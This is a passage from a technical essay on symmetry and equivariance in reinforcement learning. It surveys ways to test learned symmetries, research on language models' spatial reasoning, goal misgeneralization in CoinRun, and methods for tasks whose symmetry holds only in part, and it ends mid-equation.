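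A policy can also have a large gap and lose no reward, since an optimal policy need not be equivariant. Comparing values avoids this problem, because the optimal values are always symmetric. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* uses the relative difference |V(s) − V(gs)| / |V(s)| between the values of a scene s and its transformed copy gs. But an agent can value both scenes correctly and still choose the wrong action in one of them.

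For symmetry groups larger than a single mirror reflection, it matters whether outputs are averaged before or after they are compared. One measure in *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (2024) averages the outputs over all the transformed scenes, averages the transformed copies of the original output, and compares the two averages. With quarter turns, errors can cancel. Suppose an agent correctly steps left at the right-hand wall, but its move turns anticlockwise whenever the scene turns clockwise. It then steps down into the bottom wall and up into the top one. Over the four scenes it makes each move once, as an equivariant agent would, so the two averages agree and the measured error is 0. The gap above compares the scenes one by one, so it is above 0 for this agent.

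Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran a test of this kind on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any person. Without pawns or castling, a chess position has the same eight symmetries as Charniak's room. They generated 200,000 such positions and recorded the largest difference between the engine's evaluations of the eight versions of each. The evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The difference exceeded 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions, 0.25 for 0.6% and 0.5 for 0.09%. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only three- to sevenfold, and a program that looked for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

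So even a very strong player can fail to learn an exact symmetry of its game. But pawnless positions are rare in master games, and the engine may have had little practice with them. Fluri and colleagues also point out that a mismatch proves that at least one of the evaluations is wrong but does not show which.

### Training on one side and testing on the other

A more direct test is to train the agent only on scenes with the wall on its right, freeze its weights, and put it in the mirrored scenes. The share of the lesson that carries over is

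transfer = (M − U) / (B − U)

where M is the agent's score on the mirrored side, U is an untrained agent's score there, and B is the score of the same kind of agent after equal training on that side. The result is 0 if nothing carries over and 1 if everything does.

Let the score be the probability of stepping left into the left-hand wall. After one bump on the right, the transfer is 0 for the four-flag agent and 1 for the same agent with mirrored weights tied. For the agent with the always-on input, M is 0.297, U is 0.25 and B is 0.043, so the transfer is −0.23, which means the bump on the right made the agent more likely to step into the left-hand wall. The gap is positive for both this agent and the four-flag one, so a positive gap doesn't show whether an agent has learned nothing about the other side or learned the wrong thing.

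An agent may transfer poorly because it lacks the symmetry, or because the other side looks unfamiliar, as it did to the robot arms of Zhuang and colleagues, which needed only five demonstrations there to recover. Recording how quickly the agent learns the second side, as well as how well it does there at first, helps distinguish these cases. High transfer can also be misleading. In Simple Zelda, the rotated pictures let agents trained on the left win on the right through a half turn, which is not evidence that they learned a mirror symmetry.

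If retraining is impractical, the designer can transform only the test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent on grids it had to cross, then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped start with goal. It compared the agent's performance on each grid with its performance on the altered version, and concluded that the agent was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. Comparing performance is less strict than measuring the gap, because it misses changes of route that leave the score the same. It also can't show what the agent would do after one-sided training.

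### Comparing what happens inside the network

The third test uses z(s), the list of numbers that a hidden layer produces for state s. The designer records z(s) for every state, subtracts the average over all states, and computes the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when the two lists point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the average similarity of symmetric pairs is well above the average for all pairs, and higher than it was before training, the network has learned to represent symmetric states alike. Neuroscientists developed this method, called representational similarity analysis, to compare the activity of different brains.

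A network can have the symmetry even when the similarity is low. Suppose a network with two hidden numbers represents a wall on the right as (1, 0) and a wall on the left as (0, 1). Once we subtract the average, the cosine similarity between them is −1. But if mirroring the input swaps the two numbers, the policy can still be exactly equivariant. The networks of van der Pol and colleagues work this way.

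Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) propose a check for this case in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, but they haven't run it. The check fits one matrix W so that z(gs) ≈ W z(s) for all states, then measures how good the fit is. The fit should be measured on states that weren't used to find W, because a large enough matrix can fit a small set of states perfectly. For a mirror, applying W twice to z(s) should also give back z(s).

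A network may represent a direction without using it. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models text about someone turning on the spot and asked what that person would see at the end. From most layers, a simple classifier could read the direction and angle of each turn with more than 99% accuracy. Yet Llama 2 7B answered only 19% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-VL 7B 49%, while people answered all of them correctly. The researchers found that the models struggled to connect the final orientation with the object seen there.

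### Grouping states by symmetry or by move

Halvagal and colleagues applied the third test to agents that had no symmetry built in. Their main task is a labyrinth from an earlier study of mice, redrawn as a grid seen from above. The agent must make six two-way choices to reach the goal, where it receives a reward of 1, the only reward in the task. If it bumps into a wall, it stays where it is. The labyrinth branches like a tree, so it contains many interchangeable places, such as matching dead ends on either side of a fork. An MDP homomorphism merges these places, and a tabular Q-learning agent learned the merged task faster than the original.

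They trained two networks on pictures of the labyrinth, one with DQN, which is Q-learning with a deep network, and the other with PPO. Both networks had the same two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, and differed only in their final outputs. Both learned to solve the task reliably.

| Pairs of states | Share of all pairs | DQN after training | PPO after training |
|---|---|---|---|
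| Symmetric in the task | 2.4% | Similar | Not especially similar |
| Same best move | 30% | Not especially similar | Similar |

The two kinds of pair overlap, which could have made the result hard to interpret. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also share a best move, but only 5% of the pairs that share a best move are symmetric. PPO's grouping by move therefore can't be a side effect of grouping by symmetry. DQN showed a slight similarity between states with the same best move, which Halvagal and colleagues attribute to the 62% overlap. That is probably only part of the reason, because symmetric pairs make up only 5% of the pairs in that average.

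DQN learns off-policy from stored experience and PPO learns on-policy, which could also explain the difference. To test this, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with SARSA, which estimates action values as DQN does but learns on-policy. On a smaller labyrinth with four levels of choices, SARSA grouped symmetric states together, as DQN did. This is good evidence that the grouping comes from learning values rather than from storing old experience. However, the SARSA agent also received a bonus based on its distance from the goal, which might itself encourage a network to treat equally distant places alike.

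In both the DQN and PPO agents, the characteristic grouping appeared before performance peaked. PPO also trains a value estimate, which in this network shared its hidden layers with the policy. The policy's updates evidently had more influence on these layers, since the value estimate was less accurate than DQN's and the layers stayed organised by move.

### Same value, opposite moves

Two states can have the same value and need opposite moves, so equal values don't show that a DQN agent has solved the problem of the two walls. In one scene in Charniak's room, the agent is at (2, 5), against the right-hand wall, the goal is at (2, 2), and the best move is left. In the mirrored scene, the agent is at (2, 1), the goal is at (2, 4), and the best move is right. Both scenes have a value of 0.81. A third scene differs from the first only in that the goal is one cell further away, at (2, 1).

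| Scene | Q(left) | Q(right) | Q(up) and Q(down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand wall, goal three moves away | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Mirror image, at the left-hand wall | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.656 |
| Right-hand wall, goal four moves away | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.590 |

As lists of four numbers, the first two rows are 0.115 apart, while the first and third are 0.143 apart. Training a network to predict Q therefore favors placing the mirrored scene closer to the first scene than the third, which needs the same move as the first. Training it to output the best policy favors the opposite arrangement, because the outputs for the first and third scenes are identical, "left" with probability 1, and the output for the mirrored scene is as different as possible. This would explain why DQN and PPO arrange the same labyrinth so differently.

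The DQN network can't represent the two walls identically, though, because identical hidden numbers would give identical Q estimates, and the agent would make the same move at both walls and be wrong at one. It needs a shared code for "three moves from the goal, beside a wall", a separate code for the side, and a rule that swaps left and right when the side changes. High similarity is evidence for the shared code but not for the rule. In the labyrinth, 38% of the symmetric pairs need different moves, so DQN must have kept some information that separates them, but it may have learned the right move for each place separately.

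The evidence is also ambiguous because symmetric states always have equal values, so a network that merely groups states by value will group symmetric states too. A stricter test would compare symmetric pairs with non-symmetric pairs of equal value. The one-sided training test would show more directly whether an agent has learned the symmetry, but the agents in this study practised on the whole labyrinth.

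### CartPole, Pong and other Atari games

Halvagal and colleagues repeated the comparison on CartPole and Pong, using mirrored states as a partial stand-in for all symmetric states. For CartPole they sampled 500 states and their mirror images. Both networks gave similar codes to states where the agent pushed the same way, and opposed codes to states where it pushed different ways. Only DQN gave a state and its mirror image more similar codes than it gave random pairs of states.

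These two findings about DQN are hard to reconcile, because a mirrored CartPole state should need the opposite push and so get an opposed code. The learned policy may not have been symmetric. The mirroring may also have been incomplete, since the paper describes it as reversing position and velocity and doesn't mention the pole's angle. In Pong the pattern was closer to the labyrinth's but weaker. DQN's codes for a scene and its top-to-bottom flip were slightly more similar than its codes for random pairs of scenes. PPO's codes weren't, and they grouped by move only in the last layers.

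Next they tested whether the difference helps when an agent moves to a new game. They trained each agent on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replaced its output layer, and trained it on a second game. Breakout and Space Invaders look roughly the same when mirrored left to right, and Pong does when flipped top to bottom. The table shows the change in average score on the second game compared with an agent that started from scratch, over three runs.

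| First game | Second game | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | +0.75 | −0.41 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | +1.30 | −0.07 |
| Breakout | Pong | +0.91 | −3.79 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | −5.89 | −4.17 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | +0.01 | −0.55 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | +0.89 | +1.10 |

(The paper prints −3.98 for PPO from Breakout to Pong, but the two averages it gives differ by 3.79.)

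DQN gained or broke even in five of six cases, while PPO gained in one. Halvagal and colleagues link DQN's large loss from Space Invaders to Pong to the change in mirror direction, but Breakout to Pong involves the same change and DQN gained there. Several of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs. With 200 million steps on the first game, the benefit mostly disappeared or became a loss. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between symmetric representations and transfer as a correlation, and suggest training PPO with an added symmetry objective to test whether the link is causal.

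### What a language model represents depends on the prompt

In the same study, the researchers ran the third test on a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had to find its way to a goal in a labyrinth with 15 junctions using a written description. They numbered the junctions at random and described the same labyrinth in six ways, including a tree drawn in text characters, a list of connections and a table of neighbours. They then compared the model's internal activations for different starting junctions.

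Junctions with the same best move had similar representations under all six descriptions, as in PPO. Symmetric junctions had similar representations only under some. To count as evidence of symmetry, they had to be more similar than junctions at the same depth in the tree. They clearly were when the tree was drawn, and to a lesser extent when its connections were listed in tree order, but not when the same list was shuffled. The test's result can therefore depend on the description, even for one model on one task, so a designer should run it with the prompt the agent will actually receive.

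Training data can matter as much as the prompt. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained three versions of GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million parameters, on written paths through a 4-by-4 grid whose cells had random two-letter names. One version learned to continue random walks. Another read a path that visited every cell exactly once, then had to write the shortest route between two cells. In this second model, cells on opposite sides of the grid's central horizontal line had almost identical representations, which the researchers call a mirroring effect. (Their examples pair cells that would be mirror images on a 3-by-3 grid but not on a 4-by-4 one, so the exact pairing is unclear.)

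This model, which gave mirrored states similar codes, generalised badly. It found every shortest route on the kind of problem it had trained on, but only 3.6% of routes from edge to edge on a 5-by-5 grid, and none when the path it read had a different length. The random-walk model had no such mirroring and developed something like a map with two coordinates. It predicted the next step on 5-by-5 grids with 98.3% accuracy. Baumgartner and colleagues regard the mirroring as a shortcut that exploits regularities in the training paths, but they didn't test whether it caused the failures.

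The third version was the second one after further training on random walks. It reached 42.2% on 5-by-5 grids, a large improvement. However, it still relied on the direction words in the text at every layer, while the random-walk model no longer needed them after its eighth layer.

### Language models that prefer one direction

Other language models behave as if they always faced the same way. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) introduces text-only tasks about a person standing on a grid with x and y coordinates, and tests 14 models on them with prompts alone: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, a vision-language counterpart of each, GPT-OSS 20B, Olmo 32B, a 32B Qwen model with and without vision, Llama 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro.

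In one task, the model had to describe where a block was relative to a person facing a given direction. Qwen2.5 7B scored 77 out of 100 when the person faced the positive y direction, which is up on an ordinary graph. It scored 52 and 44 when the person faced the two x directions, and 38 when the person faced the negative y direction. The written reasoning often began correctly and then went wrong. After stating that negative x was on the person's right, a model might conclude that smaller x values were on the left, as they would be for someone facing up the graph. An agent with this fault would know where both walls were but confuse them after a half turn.

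Stronger models did much better. When each move also turned the person, GPT-4o followed every one-step direction correctly but only 44% of four-step ones. Gemini 3 Pro got them all right. It did less well on some other tasks, such as naming the shapes of block structures (87 out of 100), and scored lowest, 62, on a harder task that combined navigation with identifying and locating such structures. Fine-tuning on 3,000 examples raised Llama 3.1 8B from 33% to 82% on following directions, so a small model can learn much of the skill.

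The problem looks most like Charniak's in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026). Nine language models moved through grids by choosing up, right, down or left, seeing only the 5-by-5 area around them and whatever they had already uncovered. Many favoured up and right and got stuck in corners with walls above and to the right, sometimes for more than 100 moves.

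In the easiest grid, Llama 3.3 70B uncovered 35% of the cells and Mistral Large 30%, while random moves uncovered 54%. Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 235B and QwQ 32B also did worse than random moves. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS 120B uncovered at least 99%, and GPT-5 reached the goal in every run on all three grids. Worked examples in the prompt generally reduced the preference for right, but they lowered Llama's success rate at reaching the goal from 100% to 38%. Running the same models on mirrored grids would measure this preference more cleanly, because a model that prefers right should do better when the traps are on the left.

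Later results suggest the same for models that also process images. *MetaSpace* (2026) tested six agents driven by such models, and all did poorly at converting directions between their own viewpoint and a fixed one. They often recognised which viewpoint they needed but made the error in the conversion. *MaRiO* (2026) changed which compass word went with forward, left, right and backward, and found that models reacted in different ways. Neither result shows that the preference is permanent, and Gemini 3 Pro's scores suggest that it shrinks as models improve.

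### The coin at the right-hand end

Reinforcement-learning agents can learn a habit of going in one direction from their training levels alone. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran and jumped competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent do this much less often.

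Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just going right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran on through it every time. PPO's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so the value estimate had learned to use the wall as a stand-in for the coin, while the policy had learned to go right.

A mirror-equivariant policy couldn't have learned to move right in every level, because it would have to move left in a mirrored level. But mirror symmetry allows several other habits that produce the same behaviour in training.

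| Habit | Does mirror equivariance rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Move right in every level | Yes |
| Keep going the way the character faces | No |
| Run away from the starting point | No |
| Run to the wall at the end of the level | No |

An agent with any of the last three habits would still run past a coin in the middle of a level. Adding mirrored copies of the training levels wouldn't help, because mirroring moves both the coin and the end wall to the left, so the coin is still always at the end. Placing the coins at random worked because they were no longer always at the end.

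Mirror symmetry would have a larger effect in another of their experiments, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the trained agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Suppose a maze and its mirror image are equally likely to appear in training. The agent learns to go to the upper right in both. If its policy is equivariant, what it learns in the mirrored maze also makes it go to the upper left of the original maze when the cheese is there. The agent therefore has to use the cheese's position to choose a corner.

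This argument doesn't work for CoinRun, because its levels always start on the left and the agent can use the level itself to tell the two ends apart. Even in the maze, the agent learns only to tell the two upper corners apart, and it might still go to a corner when the cheese is in the middle. Some of the other habits Langosco and colleagues found have nothing to do with mirror symmetry. One agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line in 89% of tests, and another collected keys it had no use for.

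The passable wall doesn't show which of the first three habits in the table the CoinRun agent had, because the agent always reached it from the left. A mirrored level with the coin in the middle would show this. An agent that always moves right would press against the wall where it started. An agent that keeps going, or runs away from the start, would run left past the coin. An agent that had learned to collect coins would stop for it.

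## When the symmetry holds only in part

Building in a mirror symmetry stops an agent from learning that one direction is always correct, but it can also make the agent repeat a good move where that move fails. Suppose Charniak's room has an obstacle in cell (2, 2), and the state lists only the cells of the agent and the goal. With the agent at (3, 4) and the goal at (1, 4), the best plan is two steps up. In the mirrored scene, with the agent at (3, 2) and the goal at (1, 2), the first step up hits the obstacle, and the shortest path takes four moves.

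An agent with tied weights has to give "up" the same value in both scenes. Suppose it learns by Q-learning and meets both equally often. On the right, the move leads to a cell next to the goal, so the target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the left the agent stays where it is, so the target is 0.9 times its own estimate q. The shared estimate settles at the average:

q = ½ (0.9 + 0.9q), which gives q = 0.818

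The true values of stepping up are 0.900 on the right and 0.656 on the left. Every other move scores at most 0.729, so an agent that takes the top-scoring move steps up in both scenes. On the left, it keeps bumping into the obstacle until time runs out.

The bumps add left-hand records to the agent's experience, which lowers the estimate. Once fewer than about 30% of the records of this move come from the right, the estimate falls below 0.729 and the agent stops stepping up on either side. It then takes the four-move detour on the right too, where nothing is in the way.

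The error also occurs in places where nothing blocks the agent. The table goes down the same two columns, with the goal still in the top row.

| Agent's row | True value of "up", right side | True value of "up", left side | Tied estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.656 | 0.818 |
| 4 | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0.736 |
| 5 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.663 |

In rows 4 and 5, stepping up works equally well on both sides. The estimates there are wrong only because they build on the estimate in row 3.

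### How far one mismatch can spread

*Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, by Junwoo Chang and colleagues, bounds this kind of error by comparing the real task with an averaged one. In the averaged task, the reward and transition probabilities of each state-action pair are the averages over its transformed copies. In the averaged version of the room, stepping up from (3, 4) or (3, 2) succeeds half the time.

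Two numbers measure how far the real task is from the averaged one at a given pair. ε_R is the difference in reward. ε_P is the difference in transition probabilities, from 0 if they agree to 1 if they have no outcome in common. It is 0.5 for the step into the obstacle, and also 0.5 for the unobstructed step on the other side. One round of the Bellman update then differs between the two tasks by at most

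δ = ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P

where V_max is the largest possible size of a value, R_max / (1 − γ), for rewards no larger than R_max. The last term is there because shifting a share ε_P of the probability from one outcome to another can change the expected next value by at most 2 V_max ε_P.

The limit on the values takes two more steps. Let D be the largest difference between the optimal action values of the two tasks. Applying the real task's update to both sets of values shrinks their difference to at most γD. Switching one of them to the averaged task's update adds at most the largest δ. Each set of optimal values is unchanged by its own task's update, so D ≤ γD + max δ, and therefore

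D ≤ max δ / (1 − γ)

Suppose the only mismatch is a reward difference of 0.1, and γ = 0.9. The gap can then be as large as 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.0, which happens if the agent meets the mismatch at every step, since 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1. Mismatches in where a move leads can matter more. With rewards of up to 1, V_max is 10, so a 1% difference in the transition probabilities gives δ = 0.18 and allows a gap of 1.8.

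The bound is a worst case and can be very loose. For the obstacle it allows a gap of 90, although no value in the room exceeds 1 and the errors in the table are at most 0.16. Because it depends only on the worst pair, it is also the same for one obstacle as for forty.

Chang and colleagues also showed the spread on a grid. They kept the obstacles fixed, rotated the goal by 90 degrees, and compared the optimal values of matching cells. The differences were largest around the obstacles and the positions they would occupy if rotated too, and shrank with distance. An equivariant DQN agent trained on the grid chose poor moves in the same regions.

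### Switching the symmetry off where it fails

Their method keeps the symmetry where it holds and drops it elsewhere. The agent has two value networks, one equivariant and one free, and a gate that decides which to use for each state-action pair. To train the gate, the method also learns an equivariant and a free predictor of what each move will do. Where the symmetry holds, both can be right. At the obstacle, the free predictor learns that "up" fails on the left and works on the right, while the equivariant one must give both sides the same chance of success, one half. The gate learns to switch to the free network for pairs where the disagreement between the predictors is more than a set number of standard deviations above its running average. A second gate does the same for the policy, and switches to the free policy if the symmetry seems to fail for any move in the current state.

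If λ is 1 where the gate drops the symmetry and 0 where it keeps it, the bound becomes max (1 − λ)δ / (1 − γ), which is zero for a perfect gate. But this bound applies to the values of a blended task, and the network that has to learn them is more restricted. Every move works the same way at (4, 4) and (4, 2), so a perfect gate keeps the symmetry there, and the equivariant network has to assign the move "up" the same value in both places. The true values are 0.810 and 0.656, so the agent's values can still be wrong when the bound is zero. Here the error does no harm, because "up" is among the best moves on both sides.

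The paper's first tests use a 15-by-15 grid with quarter-turn symmetry, where the agent sees only its own position and the goal's. Without obstacles, the gated agent matched a strictly equivariant one. With more obstacles, the strict agent got worse much faster than the others, and two methods that loosen the symmetry everywhere did only slightly better than ordinary DQN. The gated agent stayed well ahead. It also did best in two further tests. In one, the agent could cross half the obstacles for a penalty of 0.5, which breaks the symmetry only through the reward. In the other, moves went in the intended direction only 65% of the time, and the strict agent recovered somewhat because a random slip sometimes carried it past an obstacle.

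Results on simulated bodies and robot arms were more mixed:

| Task | Result for the gated agent |
|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged) | Learned fastest, but ordinary SAC ended slightly higher |
| Ant (four-legged) | Best in both speed and final return |
| Swimmer (symmetry nearly exact) | Slightly below the strict and loosened agents |
| Fetch Reach (arm moves to a point) | Level with the strict agent and one loosened agent |
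| UR5e Reach (arm must also match an orientation) | Best; the strict agent and one loosened agent became unstable or collapsed |

For the continuous tasks, the researchers adapted one of the loosened methods instead of reproducing it in full, so the adapted version's collapse on the last task is weak evidence against the original method.

The gate requires extra networks, and its best threshold depends on how common the mismatches are. Treating only the most extreme disagreements as broken symmetry helped on Ant, but a lower threshold worked better on Fetch Reach. If something like gravity breaks the symmetry everywhere, the gate mostly selects the free network, and the agent gains little over an ordinary one.

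### Loosening the constraint everywhere

An older approach gives every layer of the network some freedom to be asymmetric. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, write each layer's weights as W = A + B, where A is equivariant and B is free, and penalise B much more heavily than A. Suppose the best weights for stepping into a wall are −0.8 on the left and −0.6 on the right. The penalty is lowest when A holds −0.7 for both sides and B holds −0.1 for the left and +0.1 for the right. If the penalty on B is half the sum of its squares, it comes to 0.01, compared with 0.5 if B held the full weights. The network therefore fits as much as it can with A and uses B for the remainder.

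In tests on predicting physical motion, this network matched an equivariant one when the symmetry was exact and matched an ordinary one when the assumed symmetry was wrong. It beat both when the symmetry was approximate, as with a double pendulum in the wind.

For reinforcement learning, Finzi and colleagues put these layers into SAC and trained simulated walkers. Many of these bodies have a front-back symmetry that the reward for moving forward breaks. Learning was faster on every body except Humanoid, where training became unstable. Using the layers only in the policy helped little, so the value network mattered, as it did for Nie and colleagues' humanoid. In networks that predicted a body's motion, the layers cut the error over 100 steps from 3.9% to 2.75% on Swimmer but raised it from 16% to 20% on Ant.

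*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* uses a similar sum but penalises the free part's output, with a weight β. A large β gives the equivariant network, and a β of zero gives the free one. The paper calls this a dial and "not a free lunch", since someone still has to choose the setting. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) instead tries to learn from the data how far to loosen each layer.

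Another method relaxes the weight sharing inside a convolution. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) builds each kernel from several shared ones and gives each transformation its own weights for combining them. If those weights are the same for every transformation, the layer is exactly equivariant. In *Approximate Equivariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) used these layers in agents that learn from images, and altered some standard control tasks to break their symmetries. The table gives the reward per episode for each method's best policy.

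| Task | Version | Loosened symmetry | Exact symmetry | No symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | original | 389 | 522 | 309 |
| Acrobot | tilted gravity | 471 | 382 | 358 |
| CartPole | original | 876 | 881 | 881 |
| CartPole | actions repeat in one region | 859 | 749 | 855 |
| Reacher | original | 903 | 950 | 519 |
| Reacher | actions reverse in some regions | 757 | 707 | 243 |

Park and colleagues conclude that loosening the symmetry constraint does not hurt performance when the symmetry is exact. That holds for CartPole but not for the best Acrobot policies. Loosening clearly helped in two of the three altered tasks. On the third, Reacher, the uncertainty ranges overlap. On a fourth task, catching a ball in a cup, all the methods scored about the same.

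They also tried trading shares, treating market patterns as roughly the same at different times and speeds. Their best agent earned 12.0% a year, plus or minus 3.4 points. Buying equal amounts of every share and holding them earned 10.4% with less risk relative to the return, so this is little evidence for the method.

### Correcting the maps or shrinking the group

Sometimes the symmetry is real but the designer has described it wrongly. Suppose a robot's left arm is rusty and needs twice the torque of the right one. Copying the right arm's torque to the left moves the left arm too little, but doubling the copied torque gives a true mirror image, as long as the motor can deliver it. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (Abreu, Reis and Lau, 2023) presents a method that learns such factors during training. It compares the policy's actions in a scene with its actions in the mirrored scene and fits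 a straight line between them for each motor. A penalty then pulls the policy towards the corrected symmetry.

The map and the policy therefore each adjust to the other. This could go wrong if the policy is lopsided only because its experience was, since the map would then treat a bad habit as a physical fault such as rust. The method limits this risk by changing the map gradually and giving less weight to factors that keep changing. On a simulated four-legged ant, it recovered from large mismatches and did as well as or better than other symmetry methods in most tests. But each factor is the same in every state, so the map could not represent an obstacle that matters in only one place.

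*Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) assumes even less and learns the symmetries themselves. Each symmetry is a pair of matrices, one that transforms the network's internal code for a state and one that relabels the actions. Training penalizes any change in Q when both are applied. This penalty is also zero for a pair that changes nothing, so it is not enough on its own to learn a useful symmetry.

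The simplest alternative is to use a smaller group. The obstacle at (2, 2) lies on the room's falling diagonal, so reflection across that diagonal is still a symmetry, and the designer can tie weights for it exactly but must drop the other six changes. This is safe and needs no extra networks, but it loses a lot of symmetry. Only 16 of the 96 combinations of an open cell and a move lead into the obstacle or one of its images, yet the smaller group drops the six changes for the other 80 as well. An obstacle at (2, 1) would leave no symmetry.

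### When a wrong-looking symmetry helps

A transformation can fail to match the task in two ways, with very different effects. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them for each pair of a situation x that occurs and a transformation g.

| Type | Does the transformed situation gx occur? | Does the right answer transform to match? | Example in the room with the obstacle |
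|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | Stepping into the side walls |
| Incorrect | Yes | No | Stepping up from (3, 4) and from (3, 2) |
| Extrinsic | No | The question doesn't arise | Agent at (2, 4), whose mirror image is inside the obstacle |

The same symmetry can be correct for some inputs, incorrect for others and extrinsic for the rest. Rotating a printed digit by a half turn is correct for 0, which stays a 0, incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for 4, because an upside-down 4 isn't a digit.

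Where the symmetry is incorrect, it limits how accurate a symmetric network can be. A network that must give every member of an orbit the same label does best by picking the most common one, and it gets the rest wrong. A network that predicts numbers does best by averaging the answers after turning each one back to a common pose. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this limit on a simulated robot that learned by imitation to stack two objects or sort them. Mirror symmetry is correct for stacking. In sorting, the red cube always goes left and the yellow triangle right, so the mirrored answer is wrong and a mirror-symmetric policy can only guess. If a share c of the jobs is stacking, the highest possible success rate is 0.5 + 0.5c. The symmetric policy's success rate stayed close to that limit as c varied, while an ordinary network's hardly changed.

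In extrinsic cases, by contrast, the transformed situation never comes up, so the network's output for it does no harm, and the constraint may still steer learning in a useful direction. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, trained robot arms with a tilted camera. Turning the objects on the table is a true symmetry of the task, but turning the picture isn't equivalent to turning the objects, because the camera sees the table at an angle. Even so, networks built to respect turns and flips of the picture learned better than every alternative on five tasks. Their advantage shrank as the camera dropped towards the table, especially between 30 and 15 degrees.

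The same researchers then flipped the camera image at random at every step. A scene and its flipped image now both occurred and needed the same action, so the symmetry built into the equivariant agent was incorrect. That agent barely learned, while the ordinary one still found a useful policy.

Extrinsic symmetry can hurt performance. In a second sorting test by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the two sides of the table had different shades of grey, so mirrored scenes never occurred. The symmetric policy could only tell left from right by learning which of ten shades belonged to which side. The ordinary network could use position directly, and it succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the symmetric policy. An extrinsic symmetry is a poor choice when it hides information the answer depends on, as it did with the aerodynamics data.

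The distinction also suggests a simple repair for the room, which is to include the obstacle in the agent's picture. The mirrored picture then has the obstacle on the right, which never happens. The two scenes are no longer mirror images, so a tied network can give "up" a high value in one and a low value in the other. This changes the mismatch from incorrect to extrinsic. Park and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain why the exactly symmetric agent did fairly well on the altered Reacher, where it could perhaps work out the change from its camera images.

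### Signs in training that a symmetry is false

A designer can test a symmetry on recorded moves before training, but some mismatches only show up once the agent reaches them. A first sign is that the tied agent levels off, even with more data, while an ordinary agent keeps improving. Splitting the results by side is more informative. In the room, the tied agent's estimated return is 0.818 from both starting points, but taking the top-scoring move earns it 0.9 on the right and 0 on the left.

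The errors in the value updates help locate the cause. At the obstacle, the target for "up" is 0.082 above the shared estimate on the right and 0.082 below it on the left, and training does not remove these errors. Under a true symmetry, the average error on each side would go to zero. One row lower, the estimates are also wrong, but both targets are 0.736, so the update errors vanish. Lasting errors with opposite signs on the two sides therefore mark where the symmetry breaks, but not the other states whose estimates are wrong as a result. The disagreement between an equivariant and a free predictor also marks where the symmetry breaks, and the designer can log it without using the gate.

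Networks with loosened layers can also help check which symmetries hold. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (2023) proves that if the weights for the different transformations start equal, training preserves the symmetries that the inputs and outputs share and lets the others break. The weights that drift apart then show which transformation breaks the symmetry. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the weights mostly spread out more, or varied more between runs, on the altered tasks than on the originals. Finzi and colleagues found that during training, their networks settled much further from equivariance on data with only partial symmetry than on data with exact symmetry.

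Such checks can miss a break in the symmetry if they use the wrong transformations. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* points out that a disturbance along the vertical axis looks the same after any turn about that axis, so a test limited to those turns would miss it. Likewise, a test that used only the falling-diagonal mirror would miss the obstacle at (2, 2).

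If a network's symmetry constraint is loosened, its weights may also drift away from symmetry because the data come mostly from one side, even when the task is symmetric. As with recorded transitions, the designer should try a few moves on the side with little data before dropping the symmetry.

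## When a symmetric situation needs an asymmetric choice

Even a symmetry that holds exactly can cause trouble in a state that it leaves unchanged. If gs = s, an equivariant policy has to satisfy

π(ga | s) = π(ga | gs) = π(a | s)

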